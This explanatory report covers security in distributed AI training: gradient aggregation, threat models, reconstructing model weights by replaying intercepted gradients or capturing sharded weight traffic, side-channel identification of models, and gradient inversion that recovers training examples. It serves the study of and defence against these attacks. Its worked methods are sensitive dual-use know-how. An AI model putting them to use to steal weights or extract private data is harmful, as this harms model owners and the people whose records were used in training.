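# Gradient aggregation in distributed training: how its security affects training speed and the confidentiality of the model

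## How do machines training one model combine their gradients, and who could interfere?

Gradient aggregation is the step in distributed training where the machines training one model combine their gradients, which are each machine's calculations of how to adjust the model to improve it. Large models depend on this step because training on one chip would take far too long. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports running a model of two trillion weights on 12,288 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Machines in such a run exchange gradients at every training step, over cables and switches and, in some projects, over the public internet. Anyone who can read or tamper with that exchange may be able to copy the model, learn about the training data, or slow and spoil the run. Defences use extra bandwidth or computing time, or reduce model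 quality.

### Weights, gradients and the update step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, passes it through layers of multiplications and additions with those weights, and predicts the next word. Training means showing the model examples, measuring its error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

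Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PyTorch Distributed*, break each training step into three parts. The forward pass runs examples through the model and computes the loss, a single number for the size of the error. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and finds, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. Finally the optimizer moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

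w ← w − η·g

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.48. Most large runs use a more complex optimizer, such as AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight. Those averages use a lot of memory, but each update still depends on the new gradient.

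In data parallelism, every one of n workers holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the examples. The workers then average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

If the shares are the same size, this average equals the gradient that one machine would have computed on all the examples together. The copies start from the same weights and apply the same average, so they stay identical. Li and colleagues chose to average gradients for this reason. Letting each machine update its weights alone and then averaging the weights is not equivalent to training on one machine, especially when the optimizer uses past gradients that differ between machines.

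### Averaging through a server or around a ring

The simplest aggregator is a central server that adds up the workers' gradients and sends the result back to each worker. If the gradient takes up G bytes, each worker sends and receives only G bytes per step, but with n workers the server receives and sends n·G. With 100 workers and a gradient of 140 gigabytes (GB), that is 14 terabytes in each direction per step. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (Sapio, Canini and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to split the job among several servers that each handle part of the weights. The paper proposes moving the addition into the network switch, which sums the workers' data as it passes through and sends back only the total.

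Most clusters use an all-reduce instead of a server, which leaves every worker with the sum of the gradients. The common version arranges the workers in a ring, and each worker sends only to the next. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces a ring of three GPUs in symbols, which the table below replaces with numbers. Each worker cuts its gradient into three chunks, a, b and c. Each chunk in the table holds one number, though a real chunk holds millions or more.

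| After | Worker 1 (a, b, c) | Worker 2 (a, b, c) | Worker 3 (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 9 | 4, 1, 4 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Step 1 | 1, 2, **11** | **5**, 1, 4 | 7, **4**, 2 |
| Step 2 | 1, **6**, 11 | 5, 1, **15** | **12**, 4, 2 |
| Step 3 | **12**, 6, 11 | 5, **6**, 15 | 12, 4, **15** |
| Step 4 | 12, 6, **15** | **12**, 6, 15 | 12, **6**, 15 |

Steps 1 and 2 form the reduce-scatter phase. In step 1, worker 1 sends its chunk a to worker 2, which adds it to its own chunk a to get 1 + 4 = 5. At the same time, worker 2 sends b to worker 3, and worker 3 sends c to worker 1. In step 2, each worker passes on its new running sum. Worker 3 then has the complete sum for a, worker 1 for b, and worker 2 for c. Steps 3 and 4 form the all-gather phase, in which the complete sums travel round the ring and overwrite the partial ones. Every worker ends with the sums 12, 6, 15, divides them by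 three, and applies the average gradient 4, 2, 5.

The traffic follows directly. Each phase has n − 1 steps, and in each step a worker sends one chunk of G/n bytes. Over both phases a worker therefore sends

2 · (n − 1)/n · G bytes

and receives as much. Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, proved that no method can beat this, as long as nobody compresses the data and the workers do all the adding. For a single number spread over n workers, they showed by induction that at least 2(n − 1) messages must pass: roughly, n − 1 to bring the contributions together and n − 1 to hand out the result. Sharing that load evenly among n workers gives the formula. The ring has a weakness that they also point out. The number of steps grows with the number of workers, so any fixed cost per message grows too.

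For a model of 70 billion weights, with 2 bytes for each number in the gradient, G is 140 GB. Three workers would each send about 187 GB per step, eight would each send 245 GB, and a thousand would each send just under 280 GB. The amount each worker sends levels off as the ring grows, which is why the method scales. The time this takes depends on the speed of the link. At 50 GB per second, a plausible speed between servers in a data centre, sending 280 GB takes 5.6 seconds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model of 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections and allowed for an upload speed of 110 megabits per second. At that speed, a single exchange of 280 GB would take more than five and a half hours. They reduced communication to 70 seconds per 20 minutes of computing by having each participant take 30 steps alone between exchanges and compress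 what it sent more than 146-fold.

The ring also spreads the aggregator's power to read and alter gradients across the workers and cables. In the example, someone who taps all three cables sees chunk a as 1, then 5, then 12, and learns by subtraction that the workers contributed 1, 4 and 7. A tap on one cable reveals most of the total, because every cable carries the finished sums of all chunks but one. Tampering is just as easy. If the operator of worker 2 adds 300 to chunk a in step 1, the average rises by 100 in every copy of the model, and the copies still match. If worker 1 instead forwards 120 in place of 12 in step 4, only worker 2 gets the wrong value, and its copy diverges from the others.

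### Hiding the traffic behind computation

Workers can start sending gradients before the backward pass is finished, because the last layer's gradient is ready while the chip is still working on the earlier layers. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, collects finished gradients into buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. Li and colleagues set the default bucket size at 25 megabytes as a compromise, since small buckets waste time on the fixed overhead of each message, and a single huge bucket could not be sent until the backward pass was over. All workers must send their buckets in the same order, or they would add up numbers belonging to different weights.

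On 32 GPUs, Li and colleagues found that this overlap sped up training by 38.0% for an image model (ResNet50) and 35.2% for a language model (BERT), using NVIDIA's communication library. With a slower library the gains fell to 26.8% and 21.5%, because communication took longer than the computation that could hide it. Overlap never hides all the communication. *From promise to practice* (2024) shows with timelines that the last bucket becomes ready only when the backward pass ends, and that the next forward pass cannot begin until that bucket has arrived.

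Overlapping communication with computation can reduce how much a defence slows training. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a step's forward pass takes 1 second, its backward pass 2 seconds and its communication 1.5 seconds. The step takes 4.5 seconds if these run one after another, but a little over 3 with overlap. A defence that doubles the communication time to 3 seconds lengthens the overlapped step to about 4 seconds, because a third of the added communication time overlaps with computation. The slowdown thus depends on how much spare time the run had for communication before adding the defence. It also depends on whether the defence can work bucket by bucket, because one that needs the complete gradient before it can start prevents the overlap.

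The share of gradient communication that can overlap with computation varies widely. Sapio and colleagues profiled eight models on eight workers at different emulated network speeds. At 10 gigabits per second, a recommendation model called DeepLight spent 97% of each step communicating, and only 2% of that communication could overlap with computation. At 100 gigabits per second, ResNet50 spent 3% of its time communicating, and nearly all of that overlapped. Their GPUs were already two generations old, and faster chips shorten the computation, which leaves less time for overlap. In large language-model runs, however, gradient exchange tends to be easier to overlap than other traffic. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient exchange on Meta's clusters as large in volume but often well hidden, while other kinds of traffic delay the computation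 directly.

Overlapping communication with computation does not help when a worker is late. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) explains that an all-reduce cannot finish on any worker until every worker has sent its part, so the others must wait for the slowest. An attacker who can delay messages can therefore slow the whole run, even without being able to read or change them.

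### When the model does not fit on one chip

Plain data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on every worker. For a model with 70 billion weights, the weights take 140 GB at 2 bytes each, and AdamW adds another 560 GB if it stores two running averages per weight at 4 bytes each. One GPU can't hold that much, so large runs split the model as well as the data.

Pipeline parallelism gives each worker some of the layers. The first worker runs its layers on a small batch of examples and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next worker. In the backward pass, gradients with respect to those activations travel the other way. The system feeds in many small batches to keep workers busy, but they still stand idle while the pipeline fills and drains. With p equally fast stages and m small batches, a pass takes m + p − 1 time slots, and each worker computes in only m of them.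 With four stages and 12 batches, each worker is idle for 3 of 15 slots, or 20% of the time. A pipeline needs much less communication than the other schemes. It also doesn't require any worker to hold the complete model, a property that *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) relied on to train a model of 8.6 billion weights on machines belonging to strangers.

Sharded data parallelism works like data parallelism, except that each worker stores only 1/n of the weights, gradients and optimizer averages. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a worker collects the missing weights for a group of layers from the others, computes with them, and discards them. It collects them again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter, the same operation as in the first half of the ring, then leaves each worker with the summed gradient for its own shard. Each of these three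 exchanges moves (n − 1)/n · G bytes per worker. An ordinary all-reduce needs only two, so sharding makes the traffic 1.5 times as large, or nearly 420 GB per worker per step in the 70-billion example. Fan and colleagues add that if a step consists of several small batches, the exchanges repeat for each one. The important change for confidentiality is that the weights themselves now cross the network at every step, whereas plain data parallelism sends only gradients once training has begun.

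Real training runs mix these methods, often with tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications between chips and needs very fast links. Fan and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the weights are sharded within a small group of GPUs on the fastest connections, and the groups exchange gradients once per step over slower ones. If eight GPUs share one copy of the 70-billion model, each handles an eighth of the gradient and sends about 35 GB to its counterparts in other groups. In that arrangement, an attacker can get weights by tapping the links inside a rack and gradients by tapping the cable between racks.

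### What counts as fast, and what counts as confidential

Throughput, the amount of training data processed per second, is easy to measure but can mislead. People who train models care about the time needed to reach a given quality, which is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps. A change that shortens each step can still lengthen training if it makes the steps less useful. Sapio and colleagues estimated that sending only the largest 1% of the gradient's entries would let a recommendation model called NCF process its batches 4.07 times as fast on a slow network, but the model failed to converge at that setting. Sending 10% increased speed by only 5% and lowered the model's hit rate from 95.8% to 93.6%. A defence that discards or blurs gradients needs the same scrutiny, because throughput may not reflect the harm it does to training.

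Confidentiality divides similarly into model confidentiality, which means keeping the trained weights from anyone not entitled to them, and data confidentiality, which means the same for the training examples. A company that trains on public web pages may care only about the weights, which were expensive to produce. Hospitals that jointly train a diagnostic model may be willing to publish the weights but legally required to protect patients' data. Protecting one does not necessarily protect the other. Federated learning, for instance, keeps the examples on each participant's machines but normally gives every participant the current model.

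### Who could interfere

The potential attackers differ in what they can reach.

An attacker who can read network traffic sees whatever the workers exchange, which may be gradients, running sums, activations or weights. Encryption prevents this but takes time. Some attackers can also change, drop or delay messages. Cryptographic authentication detects changed messages, but it cannot prevent messages from being dropped or delayed.

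A dishonest worker is harder to deal with because it is a legitimate participant with all the keys. It can send any gradient it likes, and plain averaging doesn't limit how far one worker can pull the result. Such workers are called Byzantine, a term that also covers machines that send garbage because of a fault. In ordinary data parallelism, a dishonest worker also has a full copy of the model on its disk.

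A dishonest aggregator can read each worker's gradient separately and control the average that all workers receive. If the workers combine their gradients in a ring instead, each has a small part of that access and control.

The owner of rented machines has the most power to interfere. According to Lee and colleagues, NVIDIA's protected GPUs are designed on the assumption that the attacker controls all the software on the host, including the operating system, and can physically probe the connections between chips. Only the inside of the processor packages is assumed to be safe. Without such hardware, the owner can read the weights out of memory, so they don't need to study the traffic.

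| Setting | Network reader or tamperer | Dishonest worker | Dishonest aggregator | Machine owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own cluster | Insiders and intruders | Mainly faulty chips | Only after a break-in | The company itself |
| Rented cloud | Mainly the provider | Only if the provider tampers | If the provider runs the switch or server | Main concern |
| Federated learning | Ordinary encryption handles most of it | Serious | Main concern for the data | Each participant owns its machine |
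| Open run among strangers | Varies; some runs publish the exchange | Main concern | Whoever selects the contributions | Each participant owns its machine |

A company's own cluster is mostly safe from sabotage by outsiders, but it can be large, and the weights of a leading model are a tempting target for an insider or a spy. Si and colleagues describe a network that joins more than 100,000 GPUs across several data-centre buildings, with many switches and long cables between them. Workers more often go wrong through faults than through sabotage. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, a model of 405 billion weights, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A chip that computes wrong numbers without anyone noticing is more insidious than an interruption, because averaging passes its errors on to every copy of the model.

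In a rented cloud, every worker runs the customer's own software, so there is little reason to distrust the workers themselves. The confidentiality of the model and the data depends instead on whether the provider, or someone who has broken into the provider's systems, can see inside the workers.

In federated learning, the participants, often phone users or hospitals, own the machines, and a central server collects updates computed on data that stays on those machines. *SoK*, a review by Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues of what distributed learners reveal to each other, rates gradients as highly exposed because attackers have reconstructed training examples from them, particularly early in training. Participants therefore have reason to distrust the server that collects their updates. The server's operator also has reason to distrust the participants, because the server cannot inspect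 their data. With phones, the operator may not know whether a thousand updates come from a thousand people or from one party posing as many, which is called a Sybil attack.

When strangers train a model together, the risks depend on whether the workers are honest and whether the organisers want to keep the model confidential. In the Covenant-72B run, at least 70 participants came and went. Each held the full model, and the organisers published the weights, so theft was not a concern. The danger was bad contributions, so a validator scored them and chose up to 20 per round, and everyone else had to trust the validator. The Agora run, with 330 contributing machines, split its model into seven pipeline stages so that no contributor would hold all of it. A Sybil attacker, one party posing as several contributors, could reassemble that model by getting a machine into each stage.

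## Can someone who reads the gradient traffic copy the model?

Someone who reads the gradient traffic can copy the model if they capture the averaged gradient at every step and know the weights at some point in the run. They can then apply the same updates as the workers and end up with the same model. For a large model, this means capturing petabytes of data, which is laborious. Some common training methods make copying far easier because they send the weights themselves over the network. Encryption prevents both kinds of copying, although the size and timing of encrypted messages can still reveal what kind of model is training.

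The threat here is an outsider who reads the traffic without changing it. A worker in ordinary data parallelism already holds the model, so it doesn't need to eavesdrop.

### Why the gradients amount to the weights

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and the averaged gradients over three steps are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Plain gradient descent moves the weight to 0.48, then 0.49, then 0.46. An observer can get the same 0.46 by adding up the gradients (0.4), multiplying by the learning rate (0.04) and subtracting the result from 0.50. Over T steps:

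w_T = w₀ − η·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

If the learning rate changes during the run, the formula multiplies each gradient by the rate used at that step. The formula does not use the training data. The workers have already computed the gradients, which is nearly all the computation in training.

AdamW is less obvious, because its running averages never cross the network in plain data parallelism. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write its update in a form equivalent to this:

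w ← (1 − η·λ)·w − η·u, where u = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here λ is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The symbols m̂ and v̂ stand for running averages of the gradient and of its square, m and v, after a correction that depends only on the step number. Both averages start at zero and change only when a new gradient arrives:

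m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose influence; Lidin and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.95 for Covenant-72B. Neither line contains the weights, so an observer who has seen every gradient can compute m, v and u, and lacks only the starting value of w. Many runs also scale down unusually large gradients before using them, but that rule depends only on the gradient, so the observer can apply it too.

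Engineers already use this property to make backups. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) programmed a network switch to copy finished gradients to separate machines as they passed between workers. These machines had no GPUs, started with a copy of the model and ran only the optimizer step. In one test, four machines trained an image model (ResNet152) for 500 steps while one outside machine used the copied gradients to update its own copy. The researchers halted training at every second step and restored the model from the outside copy, and the loss matched that of an uninterrupted run. They also compared the weights and optimizer averages and found no difference to eight decimal places.

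Copying the model would be harder for an eavesdropper than for Checkmate. In Checkmate, the workers mark each finished chunk for the switch, and the network is set up so that no packet gets lost. An eavesdropper would have to work out which bytes belong to which weights, and could miss some. But the principle does not depend on Checkmate's design. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) uses it to bring a repaired group of GPUs back into a run. The group does no training during that step and contributes a gradient of zero, yet it reaches the same state as the others, provided it has the same checkpoint.

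Small errors do not ruin the copy, because the replayed gradients come from the original run and errors in the copy cannot affect them. If someone retrained the model independently, a rounding difference at one step would change the next gradient, and the two runs would drift apart. Missing one step of a replay does limited damage because the later gradients are still those of the original run, though missing thousands of steps could do much more. AdamW rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so missing one step at a rate of 0.0003 leaves an error of roughly that size or less in each weight, plus a disturbance to the running averages that soon fades.

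The observer also needs the optimizer's settings, which can change without notice. Late in the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues cut the rate at which they applied shared updates from 1 to 0.65 because the loss had stopped improving. An observer who didn't know about the change would have applied every later update at about 1.5 times the correct strength. But there are only a few settings, and an observer could guess them and check whether the resulting model works.

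### Where the observer starts

The easiest run to copy is one that starts from a published model. If a company adapts an open model to its private data, the observer can download the same starting weights. A run that starts from random weights may be nearly as easy to copy. Software generates those weights from a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random number generator, so anyone with the same code and seed can generate them again. An observer who is reading the traffic when the run starts may not need the seed, since PyTorch's data parallelism begins by sending one worker's weights to all the others.

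An observer can also start from a leaked checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Such a leak normally loses value as training continues, but an observer who can read the gradients can keep the stolen copy up to date until the end of the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a legitimate version of this process. A group of machines recovering from a failure copies the model from another group while training continues, stores the updates that arrive during the copying, and then replays them to catch up.

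The leaked file does not need to include AdamW's running averages. With β₂ at 0.95, a gradient's influence on v falls below 0.01% of its original size within 200 steps, so someone who recorded the few hundred gradients before the checkpoint can rebuild the averages. Backups can expose the model in the same way. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) uses gradients to record the changes between full checkpoints, because a gradient takes a third of the space of a checkpoint that includes the optimizer's averages. These backup files need the same protection as the weights.

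If the observer knows nothing about the start, weight decay helps. Applying the AdamW update T times at a constant learning rate gives:

w_T = (1 − η·λ)^T · w₀ − η · [the sum of (1 − η·λ)^(T−t) · u_t over all steps t]

The observer can compute everything after the minus sign. For the unknown w₀ the best guess is zero, because random starting weights usually scatter evenly around zero. The error in the copy is then exactly (1 − η·λ)^T times the true start. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps:

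(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

About 5% of the starting weights remains. This figure is an original calculation, not a published or measured result, and it assumes a constant learning rate, known optimizer settings, and an observer who captures every step. Published work supports the formula. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) showed that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, in which old contributions fade. Bergsma and colleagues extended this to changing learning rates and derived how much of the initial weights remains. They caution that the moving-average view ignores how earlier weights shaped later updates. This omission does not matter to the observer, because the recorded gradients already include that influence.

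The result depends most on the assumption of a constant learning rate. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the usual practice is to lower the rate along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. The average rate is then about 55% of the peak, and the same calculation shows 19% of the starting weights remaining instead of 5%. With a constant rate and only 20,000 steps, 55% of the starting weights would remain.

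Whether a copy with such an error would work is a matter of judgement. Engineers often run language models with weights rounded to 4 bits, which changes a typical weight by roughly a tenth, and the models still perform well. If the trained weights are about as large as the random ones were, a 5% error is smaller than this rounding error, so the copy would probably work. At 19%, it might need further training first. Some weights, such as biases and the scaling factors in normalization layers, are usually exempt from decay, but they rarely pose a problem because by convention they start at exactly 0 or 1.

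Weight decay helps someone reading the traffic copy the model only under some training methods. With plain gradient descent and no decay, the copy remains off by the full value of the unknown starting weights. The same is true of the method Lidin and colleagues used, in which each participant sends the change in its weights after every 30 steps. That change already includes the effect of the decay, so adding up the changes gives the total distance from the starting weights without revealing those weights.

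### How much one cable reveals

In a ring all-reduce, each cable carries the finished sums of all chunks but one. Someone who taps a single cable can therefore read 87.5% of the total gradient in a ring of eight workers and 99.9% in a ring of a thousand.

Someone tapping a single cable can also estimate the last chunk, whose finished sum doesn't cross that cable. In the three-worker example from the previous section, the finished sums were 12, 6 and 15. The cable from worker 1 to worker 2 carries the 12 and the 6, but it carries the third chunk only as a running sum of 11, before worker 2 adds its own 4. Dividing 11 by the two workers counted so far gives an average of 5.5, while the true average is 5. In a ring of a thousand workers, the running sum would lack only one contribution, so the estimate would be much closer. Tapping the next cable as well gives the exact sum, because worker 2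 sends the finished 15 to worker 3.

Other all-reduce methods do not avoid the problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that when workers combine their gradients along a tree and then broadcast the result back down, the finished gradients still cross the network.

In large runs, though, a single cable carries gradients for only part of the model. Different groups of GPUs handle different parts, and each group runs its own all-reduce. Bhardwaj and colleagues count 128 such groups in the main phase of Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. An observer would need to run at least one tap in every group at the same time. A compromised switch is a greater danger than a tapped cable, because all traffic between servers must pass through the switches at the top of the racks.

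### When the weights themselves cross the network

Sharded data parallelism is more exposed than plain data parallelism, because the workers collect each other's shares of the weights at every step. In a ring, a tap on one cable captures every share except the one the receiving worker already holds, and a tap on the next cable captures the missing share.

This removes almost every obstacle that the observer faced with gradients. The observer only has to capture one step near the end of training, and doesn't need the starting weights or the optimizer settings. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that their backup system could copy the weights directly from this traffic but would have trouble recovering AdamW's averages, which someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need. But if the workers shard the model only within a rack, the observer has to reach the links inside that rack.

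Federated learning also exposes the weights, by design. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) notes that federated learning does not aim to keep the model confidential, since all participants share it. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from copying the model, but participants can still copy it.

### The amount of data involved

In the 70-billion-weight example, one gradient is 140 GB, the same size as the model. An observer needs every gradient to reconstruct the model from the traffic, but only one copy of the weights to obtain it directly.

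| Route | Also needed | Data to store |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a finished checkpoint | Access to the storage | 140 GB |
| Capture the weights during one sharded step | Taps that cover the whole model | 140 GB |
| Record 100,000 gradients and replay them later | A start, the settings and continuous access | 14 petabytes |
| Replay the gradients live | The same, plus servers that keep pace | About 700 GB |
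| Record compressed updates, as in Covenant-72B | The same as for recorded gradients | About 110 terabytes |

Recording all the gradient traffic is impractical for most thieves. Sending 14 petabytes out of a data centre over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 130 days, while sending the finished model would take less than two minutes.

Live replay avoids the storage because the observer applies each gradient as it arrives and then deletes it, keeping only the current weights and AdamW's two averages. This takes little computing power. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the AdamW step for a model of 6.7 billion weights in half a second on one 28-core server, and in 0.18 seconds on four. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, four such servers would need about 2 seconds per step for 70 billion weights. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate that following the whole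 54-day run would take 166,000 server-hours, or about 128 CPU-only servers running around the clock. The training itself took more than 20 million GPU-hours. The hard part is keeping equipment hidden next to the network for months while it takes in 140 GB at every step.

Compression makes the observer's work easier because it leaves less data to record. The observer loses no information, since the workers update their models with the same compressed data. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant sent about 2 GB per round of 30 steps, and an average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Recording 100,000 steps at that rate would take about 110 terabytes, less than a hundredth of the uncompressed total. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the compression method, explains that participants posted the credentials for reading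 their updates to a blockchain, so an observer would not have needed to tap the network. This did no harm because the organisers published the model anyway, but a project that wanted to keep its weights secret could not use the same arrangement.

A thief would therefore prefer a stored checkpoint or a sharded step. Gradients become the better target when checkpoints are well protected and the network is not, for example when a run spans several sites. The evidence that replay works comes from backup systems and arithmetic, not from a documented theft. Most research on model theft concerns a different method. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who send many queries to a finished model and train a substitute on its answers. The substitute imitates the original's behaviour, whereas replay recovers the weights.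 In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) give one real-world example of suspected theft, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek was suspected of copying OpenAI's models, but note that no definitive evidence has confirmed it. That case did not concern gradient traffic.

### What traffic reveals when nobody can read it

Encryption hides the contents of messages but normally not their size or timing. Size alone can reveal how many weights the model has. If workers exchange uncompressed gradients at 2 bytes per number, a 140 GB gradient implies a model with 70 billion weights. Two experiments tried to identify the model from traffic patterns.

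*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs in the same server. The researchers ran a spy program on the same machine as the target, but it never saw the data the target exchanged. It measured how much the target's traffic slowed its own transfers and, where the driver allowed it, read counters that record the total traffic on each link. The 18 targets were ten neural networks in training and eight molecular simulations. The researchers recorded each target 50 times, trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best F1 scores, which combine the share of identifications that were right with the share of cases found.

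| GPUs used by the target | Google Cloud, timing only | Google Cloud, with counters | Own server, timing only | Own server, with counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 89.2% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| 8 | 73.4% | 85.4% | 82.3% | 90.9% |

Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, so the leak is real, and blocking the counters would not close it. But the task was easy, because the classifier only had to pick from 18 applications it had already seen, and the networks were small, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50 training on images of handwritten digits. The researchers did not try to recover the details of individual layers. They tested only the P100 and V100 generations of GPU and left newer links for later work. They also found a leak between separate virtual machines on one physical server, but used it to identify 3D characters the target was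 rendering, not neural networks.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from federated learning to tell convolutional networks, which mostly process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor readings. An observer at the access point saw the size, direction and timing of packets between a server and three devices: two laptops and a small embedded computer. From about five minutes of traffic, the system reached F1 scores of 99% for convolutional and 98% for recurrent networks when it had seen all the architectures before, and 91% and 88% when the test included unfamiliar ones.

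Those figures are for distinguishing convolutional from recurrent networks. Architectures within the same family, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were much harder to tell apart. Because the convolutional networks trained on images and the recurrent ones on sequences, the classifier may have partly recognised the task rather than the architecture. The experiment also assumed that each device trained one model at a time and kept a fixed hardware address.

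Even so, knowing the model's family can help an attacker who wants to slow the run. Shuvo and colleagues cut a single device's bandwidth by two-thirds, in a setting where the server waits for every device. Training took 109% longer to reach its target accuracy when they had correctly identified the model as convolutional, but only 0.1% longer when they had mistaken it for a recurrent network and attacked it accordingly. Padding packets and randomising when devices send their updates would make the traffic patterns harder to recognise, but would also use more bandwidth and add delay.

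Neither experiment recovered any weights, and an architecture contains far less information than the weights do. Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B's architecture in a few lines: 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 64 attention heads, a vocabulary of 262,208 and a few more settings. Its weights take up 144 GB and can't be worked out from packet sizes. Physical access to a chip is more dangerous. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called BarraCUDA that recovered the weights of convolutional layers from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The attack needed a probe close to the chip, and encrypting network traffic would not have stopped it.

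## Do gradients reveal the training data, and does compressing them help?

Gradients can reveal the training data, sometimes exactly. The risk is highest when an attacker sees the gradient of a small batch of examples, and it falls as each message combines more examples or training steps. Compressing gradients removes some of the information that attackers use and has defeated particular attacks, but it offers no guarantee. Differentially private training provides one by limiting each example's influence and adding noise, but it reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Neither compression nor differentially private training stops anyone from copying the model.

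This attack is called gradient inversion. The usual attacker is the server in federated learning, because it receives each participant's gradient separately. An eavesdropper on unencrypted traffic can try it too. The attack is harder for someone who sees only the average gradient, because the average mixes examples from all the workers.

### Recovering an input by division

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds one more adjustable number, the bias:

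z = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b

During the backward pass, the worker calculates an error signal s, the rate at which the loss rises as z increases. Raising w₁ a little raises z in proportion to x₁, so the gradient is s·x₁ for the first weight and s·x₂ for the second. The gradient for the bias is s.

If the input is (2, 3) and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1.0, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. An attacker can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the exact input, (2, 3), without knowing the weights. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) credits this formula to 2018 work by Phong and colleagues. In the model's first layer, the recovered input is the training example itself, such as the pixels of an image. In later layers, it is the activations that entered the layer. Leaving out the bias helps little, because the weight gradient still shows that the inputs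 were in the ratio 2 to 3.

### Why batches make recovery harder

Workers normally average the gradient over a batch. Suppose the batch also contains the input (4, 1), with an error signal of 0.3. The averaged weight gradient is then (1.1, 0.9), and the averaged bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (2.75, 2.25), a blend of the two inputs that matches neither. The attacker gets three numbers from this neuron but has six unknowns, two for each input and one for each error signal.

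But a layer has many neurons, and they don't all respond to the same examples. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs zero whenever z is negative, and an example that makes it output zero adds nothing to its gradient. If only (2, 3) activates some other neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers (2, 3) exactly. The attacker can then use a copy of the model to calculate what (2, 3) contributed to the blended neuron: (0.5, 0.75) to the weight gradient and 0.25 to the bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves (0.6, 0.15) and 0.15, and dividing gives the other example, (4, 1).

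Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) based an attack on this repeated subtraction in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. The attack finds each example's label by trying every possible label and keeping the one that predicts the observed bias gradient, and the same check rejects blends. From one gradient of a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, it recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It recovered 94.7% in batches of 128 but only 17.5% in batches of 256. The attack stalls once every remaining neuron responds to at least two unrecovered examples. In one batch of 256, it stopped after 61 images, most of which were atypical and activated rarely used neurons. People with unusual records may therefore be the most exposed.

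The conditions favoured the attacker because the network had only two layers, its weights were still random, and the client took a single training step. Most image models begin with convolutional layers, which the researchers left for future work. The attack's success also depended on the data. It recovered just 1.7% of the handwritten digits in batches of 128 from the MNIST collection.

### Guessing until the gradient matches

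A more general method works on networks where division fails. Zhu, Liu and Han, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), started with random inputs and labels, ran them through the model, and compared the resulting gradient with the real one. They then adjusted the guess to bring the two closer, and repeated the process. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x′ and label y′ that minimise

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

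where g is the observed gradient and ∇L(x′, y′) is the gradient that the guess produces. This is ordinary training turned around, with the weights fixed and the data adjustable. The original method coped with at most eight small images at a time, according to *A Survey on Gradient Inversion*.

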